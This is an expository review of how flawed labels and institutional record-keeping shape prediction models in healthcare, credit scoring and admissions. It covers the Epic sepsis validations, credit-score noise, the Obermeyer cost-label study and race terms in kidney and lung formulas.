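Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, used a common research definition called Sepsis-3. It has two parts:

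- *Suspected infection*: staff ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, the first of them between 72 hours before the order and 24 hours after it.
- *Organ dysfunction*: a standard score of organ function worsened by at least two points between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it.

In sepsis data, a suspected infection is a record of what clinicians did, so a patient with failing organs whose doctors never thought of an infection is not labeled as having sepsis.

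Analysts also have to turn the definition into code, and small choices in that code have large effects. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (2024) compares several ways of dating the onset of Sepsis-3. The training set ranged from 737 to 1,861 intensive-care admissions depending on the version and the time window, and the models' measured performance changed markedly.

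Epic Systems, which sells health-record software to hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, but several outside evaluations found that it ranked patients poorly and that its predicted risks did not match actual outcomes. One possible reason, according to Wong and colleagues, is that the model used antibiotic prescriptions as a predictor. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alarm based on the prescription can be accurate without giving the doctor any new information.

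In 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed these criticisms. Each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The old version had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, depending on the system, and the new one did better at all four.

The researchers also looked at how well the new version did before clinicians had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis. They moved the deadline for a successful prediction forward to the earliest order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which measures a sign of poor circulation. The other figures in the table use the moment when the patient met the sepsis definition:

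| Health system | AUROC | AUROC before clinicians acted | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The small drop in AUROC means that most of the model's accuracy did not come from records of doctors' reactions. However, the scores do not transfer well between health systems. A score of 20 would have raised an alarm in Michigan but not at the other three systems, even though each had tuned the model to its own patients.

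Routine blood testing also affected which cases the evaluation included. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore had to exclude patients who met the sepsis definition within that hour and had no blood count. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the results there describe only cases that developed later or in patients who already had a blood count.

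Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, without showing clinicians the scores. They compared three definitions that institutions use for different purposes:

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
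| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The patients and the scores were the same in each row. Only the rule for reading the records differed, and changing it more than doubled the number of cases. The model's AUROC was highest for SEP-1, although the hospitals had trained it on Sepsis-3.

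Part of the 0.89, and possibly much of it, came from the easy task of recognising the patients whom doctors would send home. Emergency doctors sent 68% of all patients home, and only 374 of those 135,163 people had sepsis. Among those they admitted, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75.

When Dutta and colleagues kept only the predictions made before the first order for cultures or intravenous antibiotics, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall. When they kept only those made before the first lactate order, it fell to 0.75, but another measure, which reflects how many alarms are genuine, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The lactate restriction probably left a group in which sepsis was more common and the patients were harder to tell apart, so the lower AUROC may not mean that the model relies on the lactate order. Wong and colleagues found only a small loss when they changed the deadline to the lactate order,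 but they kept the rest of the data, so the two results are not directly comparable.

How researchers combine scores makes a larger difference. The software calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and most evaluations keep only each patient's highest score before sepsis begins. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did this for 31,951 hospital stays and obtained an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.62 when they counted every prediction. Patients who stay longer have more chances to reach a high score, so the higher figure may partly reflect length of stay. Nurses, however, receive individual alarms, and in the study by Wong and colleagues, only 2 to 4% of the scores above the alarm level came within four hours of sepsis.

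These tests remove clues that came from clinicians' actions, but they don't correct the label, which still counts a case only if clinicians eventually ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. The most valuable alarm would identify an infected patient whom nobody was going to suspect. If staff ignored that alarm and never treated the infection, the evaluation would count it as a false alarm.

In hospitals that act on the alarms, the opposite can happen, because an alarm may prompt the culture and antibiotics that cause a patient to be recorded as a sepsis case. Sepsis rates in the study by Wong and colleagues stayed close to their historical levels after the new version went live, which suggests that this effect was small there.

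### Noisy scores and thin files

If few lenders have ever given someone a loan, that person's credit file contains little information. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, asked whether credit scores are less accurate for such people and, if so, whether a better model could help.

Researchers combined TransUnion credit files on 50 million Americans with property records and a marketing database to study VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, among mortgage applicants. They estimated each person's race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and used the credit bureau's estimate of income. The score's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks people by credit risk, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the lowest-income quarter of applicants.

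To get round the problem of selective labels, Blattner and Nelson looked at applicants' other debts instead of their mortgages. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan or card on file. Blattner and Nelson checked whether each person fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. Among approved applicants, this measure tracked mortgage default closely.

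Two kinds of problem could explain the lower accuracy. *Modelling bias*, as Blattner and Nelson call it, means that a formula designed for the majority fits other groups badly. Lenders are not allowed to use race in a score, so they have to use one formula for everyone. *Data bias* means that the files contain less information about some groups. A better model can fix modelling bias, but data bias would remain.

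To separate them, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 items from the credit files. They tried a logistic regression and two machine-learning methods that can capture complex patterns. To test for modelling bias, they trained a separate model for each group, and in another test gave the groups equal weight. Neither change noticeably affected the accuracy gap. The separate models also relied on much the same items in much the same way, which suggests that the old formula had not missed a pattern specific to minority borrowers.

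The credit score's AUROC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Scores were also less accurate for people who had defaulted before or never had a mortgage, and both were more common among minority and low-income applicants.

Blattner and Nelson then sorted applicants into nine types of file, by thickness, past defaults and whether the file included a mortgage. They calculated how large the accuracy gap would be if the score worked equally well for both groups within each type. For minority applicants, the different mix of files alone produced a gap of 0.025, of the total 0.054. Across the comparisons, the mix explained between 46% and 53% of the gap.

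The rest came mostly from people who had never defaulted. One possible reason is that disadvantaged borrowers use lenders who do not report to the main bureaus. Blattner and Nelson tested this by adding payday loan records, but the gap did not narrow. Another possible reason is that less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict. If so, part of the noise comes from people's circumstances, and a fuller credit file would not remove it.

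### What better credit data could change

A noisy score costs good borrowers more than it seems to, because a sensible lender gives it less weight. In a simplified version of Blattner and Nelson's model with only one source of information, the lender's estimate of an applicant's creditworthiness is

estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average

w = 1 / (1 + noise variance / variance of true creditworthiness)

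Suppose true creditworthiness has a standard deviation of 1 and the lender approves anyone it believes to be at least 0.5 above average. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 1, w is 0.5. The lender then estimates that an applicant who scores 2 above average is 1.0 above average, and approves the loan. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2.2 instead, w falls to 0.17 and the same score gives an estimate of 0.34, so the lender turns the applicant down.

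Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in minority applicants' scores is about 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. Their full model also includes the other information a lender has, such as the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. To study applicants on the edge of rejection, they used the months before inspections under the Community Reinvestment Act, when banks lend a little more freely. The act pushes banks to serve poorer areas. Minority and other borrowers who only just received loans defaulted at similar rates, 6.9% and 6.3%, so the researchers found no sign that lenders held minority applicants to a stricter standard.

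They then simulated a market in which scores were equally precise for both groups. The approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points from about 35%, which closed roughly half the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of this gain came from good borrowers whom lenders had been turning away. For low-income applicants the gain was only 0.8 points, partly because more precise scores also revealed risky borrowers whom lenders had been approving.

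These figures come from a simulation that assumes competitive lenders who know how noisy each score is. The estimate for low-income applicants is also less reliable, because the inspections had a weaker effect on lending to them. The comparison between separate and combined models doesn't depend on these assumptions and is the stronger part of the study.

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more optimistic about modelling. Their machine-learning model predicted default better than a widely used credit score, and it improved accuracy for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor data better. This is consistent with Blattner and Nelson's finding that methods tailored to a group did not close the gap between groups, because a model can improve accuracy for everyone and still be less accurate for people with thin credit files than for other borrowers.

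Credit files can also stay thin because people whom lenders reject have no chance to build up a record. Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021) quotes Blattner as saying that the data are "flawed for all sorts of historical reasons". She suggests that lenders approve some people with low scores and see who repays, much as Monedo did in Spain.

### Credit files linked to the census

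The most detailed evidence on how accurate credit scores are for different groups comes from a project with the US Census Bureau. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit files to census answers and tax returns for more than 25 million people. The researchers could therefore compare people by self-reported race, parents' income and the county where they grew up.

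They tested the calibration of a newer score, the VantageScore 4.0, which predicts whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on any account. Among people with a score of 650, the share who fell that far behind over the next four years was 61% for Black people, 52% for Hispanic people, 47% for White people and 39% for Asian people. The share was 54% for people from the poorest fifth of families and 43% for those from the richest fifth.

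If the score treated the groups alike on this test, their shares would be equal. Instead, it underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and of people from poor families, the opposite of what many critics of credit scoring would expect. The mismatch was largest among people in their early twenties, whose credit files contain little history, and it narrowed by age 30 but never disappeared.

In 2022, the company behind the score had found almost no mismatch, but it had no individual data on race and instead compared postal areas by their racial make-up. Bakker and colleagues repeated this analysis, got the same result, and showed that using postal areas was the main reason for it. As with Medicare's race codes, an inaccurate measure of group membership had hidden a real difference.

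In the 2025 version of their paper, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues also looked back at the scores of people who later went four years without falling 90 days behind on any account. Black people's scores in this group had been 71 points lower than White people's on average. Among people with no late payments of any kind between 1997 and 2020, the gap was only about 13 points. By this comparison of people with the same outcome, which researchers call *balance*, the score was unfair to Black borrowers.

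The two results are compatible. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, a safer one in which 200 will default and a riskier one in which 400 will. A score puts people into a "good" band, where 10% default, or a "poor" band, where 50% do, and these rates are the same in both groups. The good band must then contain 750 people from the safer group and 250 from the riskier one. The score is perfectly calibrated, but it is badly unbalanced, because 84% of the people who will repay in the safer group have a good score, compared with only 38% in the riskier one. When groups default at different rates, no score can be both calibrated and balanced unless it predicts perfectly.

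Noise also helps explain the calibration result. If scores are imprecise, people with a given score tend to be closer to their own group's average than the score suggests. Blattner and Nelson found a similar mismatch in their 2021 sample, and showed by simulation that noise alone can produce it if the groups' true risks differ. Bakker and colleagues report that a later version of that paper found no miscalibration among mortgage applicants, so the evidence for that narrower population is less clear.

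The census study gives less support to the idea that thin files cause most of the inequality in credit. By the age of 30, 94% of Black people had a credit file, slightly more than in the whole population, and their files averaged 10 accounts, compared with 11 for White people. Averages can hide a larger number of very thin files, and mortgage applicants are not typical of the population. But when Bakker and colleagues broke down the difference in scores between Black and White people, late payments explained far more of it than the age or type of a person's first account.

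Most of these payments were in fact late, so the score reflected a real difference. But it still matters what the credit file counts as a late payment. Among young people, the most common source was an unpaid phone, television, electricity or gas bill that had gone to a debt collector, and these debts averaged about $984. Phone and utility companies usually report a customer only when a bill goes unpaid, so years of on-time payments are not recorded. Testing calibration against recorded late payments cannot show whether a missed phone bill predicts mortgage repayment equally well for different groups.

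Income and wealth together explained at most 10 to 35% of the differences in late payment between groups. Bakker and colleagues attribute more than half of the variation between hometowns to where people grew up. Their evidence is that children who moved to places with fewer late payments were less likely to pay late as adults, especially if they had lived there longer.

### When institutional signals are safe to use

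Signals that come from an institution's own activity often predict well because they reflect what its staff observed. A doctor who orders a test at night has seen the patient, so leaving the order out of a model discards information about what the doctor noticed. Agniel and colleagues warn that health records are unsuitable for many research questions if analysts neglect their context, but they add that researchers who model hospital processes explicitly can use the records to learn about patients' health. The new Epic model supports this view. Its inputs include medications, procedures and nurses' assessments, yet it remained accurate before clinicians acted on a suspicion of sepsis. Removing every trace of human judgement would often make predictions worse, which could harm patients.

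Lenders can also legitimately consider missed payments. The borrower did miss them, and people who have missed payments before are more likely to do so again.

The defence works only while the habit behind the signal stays the same. A hospital in Boston could reasonably use the timing of its laboratory orders to forecast how many beds it will need next week. If it began testing every inpatient automatically at six in the morning, the timing would no longer be informative, just as a filled-in test field isn't when a hospital tests everyone. The same would happen if a hospital with different routines used the model. Local tuning helps with such differences, but the Epic scores show that the same number can still mean different things at different hospitals.

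A signal can also be safe to use within one institution but misleading when used to compare several. An English general practice could use its own count of diabetes codes to plan next year's appointments. If a health authority used the same count to find the sickest diabetics in the country, it would send help to patients at the practices that record codes most diligently. If it also paid practices according to the count, they would have a reason to enter more codes, and the link between the count and illness would weaken further.

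Comparing people by their records also requires that those with the same needs be equally likely to be recorded. Frequent testing is a fair sign of illness on average, but it underestimates the illness of patients whom staff test less often for other reasons, such as having to find an interpreter at night. In lending, missed payments are evidence about the borrower, but an empty file mostly reflects which lenders the person has dealt with. A lender that treats an empty file like a record of missed payments is judging applicants by its own lack of information about them.

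Models go wrong most often when they are meant to guide the same decision that produced the signal. An insurer forecasting the cost of sepsis can safely count antibiotics, because it doesn't matter to the forecast who noticed the infection first. But a sepsis alarm that relies on antibiotics goes off after the doctor has already acted. Epic removed this weakness from the second version of its alarm, but in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first.

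## Evidence from changing the label or the formula

Ordinary records can show that an institution's habits predict an outcome, but they rarely show how a particular choice of label or formula affects people. To find out, researchers keep the patients or applicants the same and change what the model predicts, which features it receives, or how a stored value is calculated. Any difference in the results then comes from that change.

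### A care programme that predicted cost

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra doctor's appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million Americans a year.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one such tool's scores, inputs and label for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. For its programme, the hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider others in the top 45%.

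The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Predicting cost was understandable, because the programme was partly meant to save money and sick people generally cost more. Obermeyer adds in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost is available in many data sets and needs no cleaning. The Society of Actuaries also judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

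By that standard, the software treated the two groups alike. Black patients with a median score went on to have average medical costs of $5,147, compared with $4,995 for White patients with the same score. But the Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions at the cut-off for automatic identification, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney results at the same scores, so differences in how doctors coded diagnoses don't fully explain the gap.

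The two findings are consistent because Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients, by an average of $1,801 a year among people with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the reasons include practical obstacles such as transport and childcare, as well as distrust and discrimination in dealings with doctors. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. A model that predicted costs accurately was therefore bound to underestimate Black patients' needs.

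The researchers then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. They looked at the 3% of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores:

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
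| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The models differed much less in how well they found costly or ill patients, so a developer who compared only overall accuracy could easily have missed the effect on race.

The study's best-known estimate is larger: removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate comes from a simulation that replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, measuring sickness by the illnesses patients actually had that year. A model has to predict those illnesses in advance, so the 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

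Doctors' judgement corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Enrolling the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

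The new labels have their own weaknesses. A count of chronic conditions relies on diagnosis codes, so it can miss undiagnosed illnesses in patients who rarely see a doctor. It also doesn't measure how much a patient would benefit from the programme. The health systems assumed that the neediest patients would benefit most, but the study did not test this.

Practice has only partly changed. Obermeyer told TIME that he and his colleagues had worked with some of the companies and removed much of the bias. But in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, and that many developers still described cost predictions as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs".

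### Knee pain and a grade from the 1950s

The hospital in the cost study already had a better label in its records, but often nobody has collected one. According to slides published by the National Academies, every hospital has X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays linked to patients' own reports of pain are much harder to find.

Radiologists commonly use the Kellgren-Lawrence grade to judge how badly arthritis has damaged a knee. The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis* reports that the grade's developers based it on White patients in the 1950s. Black patients tend to report more pain than White patients with the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may make their pain worse, or the grade may miss damage inside the knee. The right treatment depends on which is true, since surgery can only help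 with a problem in the knee.

A team led by the computer scientist Emma Pierson tested these explanations in 2021, using data from 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. A model trained on radiologists' grades would have learned to ignore whatever the grades leave out, so the team instead trained a neural network to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient had reported in that knee. If the network can predict pain from the X-ray, at least part of the cause is probably visible in the knee.

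Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Among patients with the same Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of it. Among patients with the same score from the neural network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network's score accounted for 43%. The network's score also accounted for more of the extra pain among people with lower incomes or less education, two to four times as much as the grade did.

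Two results suggest that the network had not simply learned to recognise Black patients from their X-rays and predict more pain for them. Pierson's team found that its scores still predicted pain among people of the same race. They also trained a version without any Black patients, so it could not learn to link being Black with pain, and it still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did. Versions trained on equally large but diverse groups accounted for 4.9 times as much, so the choice of patients mattered as well as the choice of label.

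The grade can influence who gets a knee replacement. In a simulation, the researchers counted a knee as potentially eligible for surgery if it had severe pain and severe damage. Measuring damage with the network instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. Nobody has shown that these extra patients would benefit from an operation. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not tell which features of the X-ray it used.

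### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

A developer who has only a flawed label can still choose the model's features. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that including every available feature can make such a model worse. The usual advice to include everything assumes that a model will ignore whatever doesn't help.

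Suppose a model already uses features X, and a developer is thinking of adding a feature Z. As before, Y is the recorded label and Y* is the true quantity. Let d be the amount by which Z changes a person's prediction:

d = E[Y | X, Z] − E[Y | X]

Among people with the same X, these changes average out to zero. Multiplying out the squared errors then gives

error with Z = error without Z + E[d²] − 2E[d · Y*]

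Here "error" means the average squared difference between the prediction and the true quantity. Whenever Z changes any predictions, E[d²] is positive and adds to the error. The last term can outweigh it only if Z raises the predictions of people whose true values are higher. If Z raises them for people whose true values are lower, both terms increase the error.

When the prediction changes in a straight line with Z, there is a simple condition for leaving Z out:

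Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y*, Z | X) have opposite signs

An extra feature Z does harm if, among people who are otherwise alike, those with more of Z have higher recorded labels but lower true values, or the reverse. It also does harm if it moves the predictions in the right direction but more than twice as far as it should.

Suppose a group of patients all have the same recorded illnesses. Half live near a hospital and cost 6,000 a year, and half live far away and cost 4,000. The distant patients see doctors less often, so they have more undiagnosed illness and a higher true need, at 5.5 points compared with 4.5. A model that ignores distance predicts a cost of 5,000 for everyone. At 1,000 per point, that corresponds to 5 points of need, which is wrong by half a point for each patient. A model that includes distance predicts every cost correctly, but those costs correspond to 6 points for the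 nearby patients and 4 for the distant ones, so it is wrong by 1.5 points for each patient and ranks the nearby patients as needier.

The main example in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' paper is a court that wants to predict crime but has records only of arrests. If two people have the same number of past arrests and one lives in a more heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because a crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrest but can worsen its predictions of crime.

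Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on health costs. They used an artificial dataset that imitates the statistical patterns of real patient records, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future cost, one with 150 features, including race, sex, age and past costs, and one with only the 128 features that described patients' current health. They then checked how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

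The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size the researchers tried, and it also selected more Black patients. Both models used the same flawed label, so the improvement came entirely from removing features. The researchers chose the 22 features by judgement and removed them together, so the test doesn't show which ones made the larger model worse.

In practice, a developer can calculate how Z relates to the recorded label but usually has no data on how it relates to the true quantity. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample of people, or simulating it under several plausible assumptions. They also prove that extra features do not cause this harm if the label's only errors are independent random noise.

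### Admissions scores and text embeddings

The theorem doesn't provide a general way to choose features. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) proposes having experts list what ought to matter and giving the model only those features.

The researchers worked with 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as the truth and created a biased label by adding points to men's scores and subtracting the same number from women's. They varied the average change from 0 to 2.5 points. They found no sign of bias in the original scores.

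Many developers would give the model *text embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a document. The researchers made embeddings of applicants' résumés, essays, transcripts and letters, and left out any field that stated gender. Gender was easy to recover from these embeddings, with an AUROC of 0.996. When the researchers replaced names, pronouns and other obvious clues with neutral wording before making the embeddings, the AUROC was still 0.81.

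To measure a model's bias, Isley and colleagues used language models to prepare a male and a female version of each application and compared the predicted scores. If b is the average number of points added for men and subtracted for women, their results give

bias towards men = −0.67 + 2b × 0.91

The figure of 0.91 reflects how strongly the embeddings reveal gender. If they revealed nothing about gender, it would be 0 and the model could not inherit this kind of bias. With b at 2.5, the same application scores almost four points higher in its male version. If the programme had admitted the top fifth of applicants by predicted score, almost none of those admitted would have been women.

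The −0.67 means that the model slightly favoured women even with unaltered scores. Isley and colleagues think the embeddings missed information that mattered to admissions officers and was related to gender, so the model used gender as a substitute. The bias nearly disappeared when they added more detailed information about applicants, so an unfair prediction does not always come from an unfair label.

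For the alternative, the researchers and the admissions staff drew up a rubric of 396 measures. The rubric included grades in particular courses, years of work experience and the strength of each recommendation, but not gender. OpenAI's GPT-5 models then scored every application on each measure. Models trained on these rubric scores showed almost no bias between the male and female versions of an application. They also selected the most balanced and highest-scoring classes at every level of artificial bias.

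A conventional test would have favoured the wrong model, because the embedding models predicted the biased scores better than the rubric models did but were worse at predicting the original scores.

The test favoured the rubric in two ways. First, the people who helped write the rubric belonged to the staff whose scores served as the truth, so it probably contained what those scores depended on. Second, the artificial bias depended only on gender, whereas real evaluators might undervalue something that women do more often, such as public service. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that a rubric model trained on such scores could give public service too little weight and still pass the test with male and female versions.

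### Race terms in kidney and lung formulas

Some values in a medical record are calculated with a formula, and the formula can contain a policy about race. A common example is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which describes how well the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories calculate it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Stanford Health Policy's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* explains that two of the most widely used equations also included whether the patient was Black. The 2009 equation multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159, because Black participants in the underlying studies had more creatinine on average at the same level of kidney function.

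Suppose two patients of the same age and sex have identical blood tests, and the equation gives 52 before the race adjustment. The laboratory reports 52 for the White patient and 60 for the Black patient. A value that stays below 60 for three months indicates chronic kidney disease, so only the White patient meets this criterion. American patients who are not on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when the value falls to 20. With the race term, a Black patient reached 20 only when the unadjusted value had fallen to about 17. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years.

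Two professional organisations helped develop a formula without race in 2021. James Diao and colleagues estimated that year that deleting the race term from the old formula would raise the share of Black American adults with chronic kidney disease from 14.9% to 18.4%. In January 2023 the national transplant network began requiring hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old formula had held back. By March 2024, according to the Associated Press, more than 14,000 people had received credit for extra waiting time, averaging about two years.

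A corrected result doesn't necessarily change a patient's care. *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough*, the study behind the Stanford brief, found that Stanford's hospitals referred Black patients to kidney specialists about as often after the switch as they would have without it.

*Spirometry* is a lung test in which a patient blows into a machine, and software compares the volume of air with the volume expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older equations also used race and set a lower expected volume for Black patients. Suppose a Black patient blows out 3.0 litres. If the expected volume is 4.0 litres, the result is 75% of normal. If the equation lowers the expected volume to 3.5 litres because the patient is Black, the result is 86%, and a rule that treats anything below 80% as impaired would miss this patient.

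In 2024, Diao and colleagues recalculated lung test results with an equation that ignores race. They estimated that one broad category of lung impairment would become 141% more common among Black Americans and 69% less common among White Americans. Annual disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for White veterans. The old and new equations predicted symptoms, new illness and death about equally well, so the race term had changed who qualified for money without improving predictions of health. *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) calls for an end to race-based assessments of workers' lung damage.

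The change to the new kidney formula has taken years. The Department of Veterans Affairs planned for all its laboratories to use it by April 2022, and most reported doing so, according to AMA's *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care*. Yet in June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation and pharmacy organisations were still calling for its use in medication decisions, HMP Global Learning Network reports. A study described in For The Record identified 48 clinical calculators with race terms and found that developers had removed race from only seven. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have since moved away from race-based tools.

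So one column of eGFR values in a model's training data may contain results from several formulas. The Digital Medicine Society warns hospitals to check outside laboratories too, because they can reintroduce old equations. An analyst can recalculate every eGFR with a single formula if the record still contains the creatinine results, but this won't change the decisions that followed from the old values. A Black patient who should have received a diagnosis in 2015 may have one dated 2018, and a model that learns from diagnosis dates will treat the patient as healthy for those three years.

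### A case where race improves the prediction

In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) found a case where leaving race out made predictions worse. They predicted which of 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, about 69% of whom were Black, would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. Two of the three researchers had led the cost and knee studies.

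Doctors usually consider a family history of this cancer a warning sign. Black participants were less likely than White ones to report one (5.9% compared with 8.4%) and more likely not to know (7.2% compared with 4.4%), even though they developed the cancer slightly more often. Zink and colleagues suspected that the family histories of Black participants were less complete. A "no" from a Black participant would then be less reassuring, since it could mean that nobody had asked or that the patient had never been told.

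The researchers compared a model without race to one that included race and weighted family history separately for each group. In the first model, a reported family history multiplied everyone's odds of cancer by 1.26. In the second model, it multiplied the odds by 1.80 for White participants and by 1.02, practically no effect, for Black participants. The second model also gave Black participants without a reported history 1.38 times the odds of similar White participants.

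Including race barely improved the ranking of patients, raising the AUROC from 0.606 to 0.613. The improvement in calibration was more useful, because the model without race had underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. When Zink and colleagues marked the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, 66.1% were Black under the model without race and 74.4% under the model with it. Removing race could therefore have left some Black patients without a recommendation for screening.

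Missing family histories can explain only part of this result. Suppose 12% of the Black participants had a family history, about twice as many as reported one, and it raised their risk as much as it did for White participants. People with unreported histories would then make up only about 6% of those who reported none, so they would hardly raise that group's average risk. A reported history should still have multiplied the odds by about 1.66. In a separate analysis of Black participants, it multiplied them by 0.98, with a margin of error from 0.72 to 1.29. Some reported histories may also have been wrong, or other differences between the groups may have weakened the link. Zink and colleagues say several effects may contribute, but the pattern remained when they adjusted for education, income and insurance and when they coded the "don't know" answers differently.

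The practical case for including race doesn't depend on settling this. Over 90% of both groups reported no family history, so most of the shift towards Black participants probably came from their higher predicted risk in general. Zink and colleagues attribute that risk to several causes, including unequal access to screening and care.

Incomplete family histories also affect decisions made without machine learning. *Incomplete Family History and Meeting Algorithmic Criteria for Genetic Evaluation* describes 101,289 patients whom an algorithm checked for signs of hereditary cancer. Its counts imply that 10.6% of patients who preferred English and 4.7% of those who preferred Spanish met at least one criterion for genetic evaluation. The share was 6% among patients with a single entry about cancer in the family and 26% among those with three or more. Some of that difference is legitimate, because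 people with more affected relatives should have more entries. But a patient whose doctor recorded only one of three affected relatives could miss an evaluation.

### Why the findings are compatible

The cost study and the cancer study seem to support opposite advice about race, but they used different labels. For the cancer study, Zink and colleagues used cancers recorded in surveys, state registries and death records. That label can miss undiagnosed cases, but it measures the true outcome much more closely than a hospital bill measures a patient's need.

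The equation for an extra feature shows why this matters. If the label is correct, E[d · Y*] equals E[d²], so adding race changes the error by

E[d²] − 2E[d²] = −E[d²]

With enough data, the error cannot rise. In the cancer study, including race raised the predictions for Black participants, who did have a higher risk. In the cost study, including race would have lowered the predictions for Black patients because hospitals spent less on them, even though they were no healthier than White patients with the same illnesses. The theorem implies that a model like that should leave race out. Zink and colleagues cite a biased label as one reason a race adjustment may fail.

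Knowing whether a race term raises or lowers an estimate is therefore not enough to judge it. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* describes a heart-disease calculator that estimates a higher risk for Black patients than for other patients with the same risk factors, which can lead doctors to prescribe Black patients more statins. Whether this helps them depends on whether their risk really is higher.

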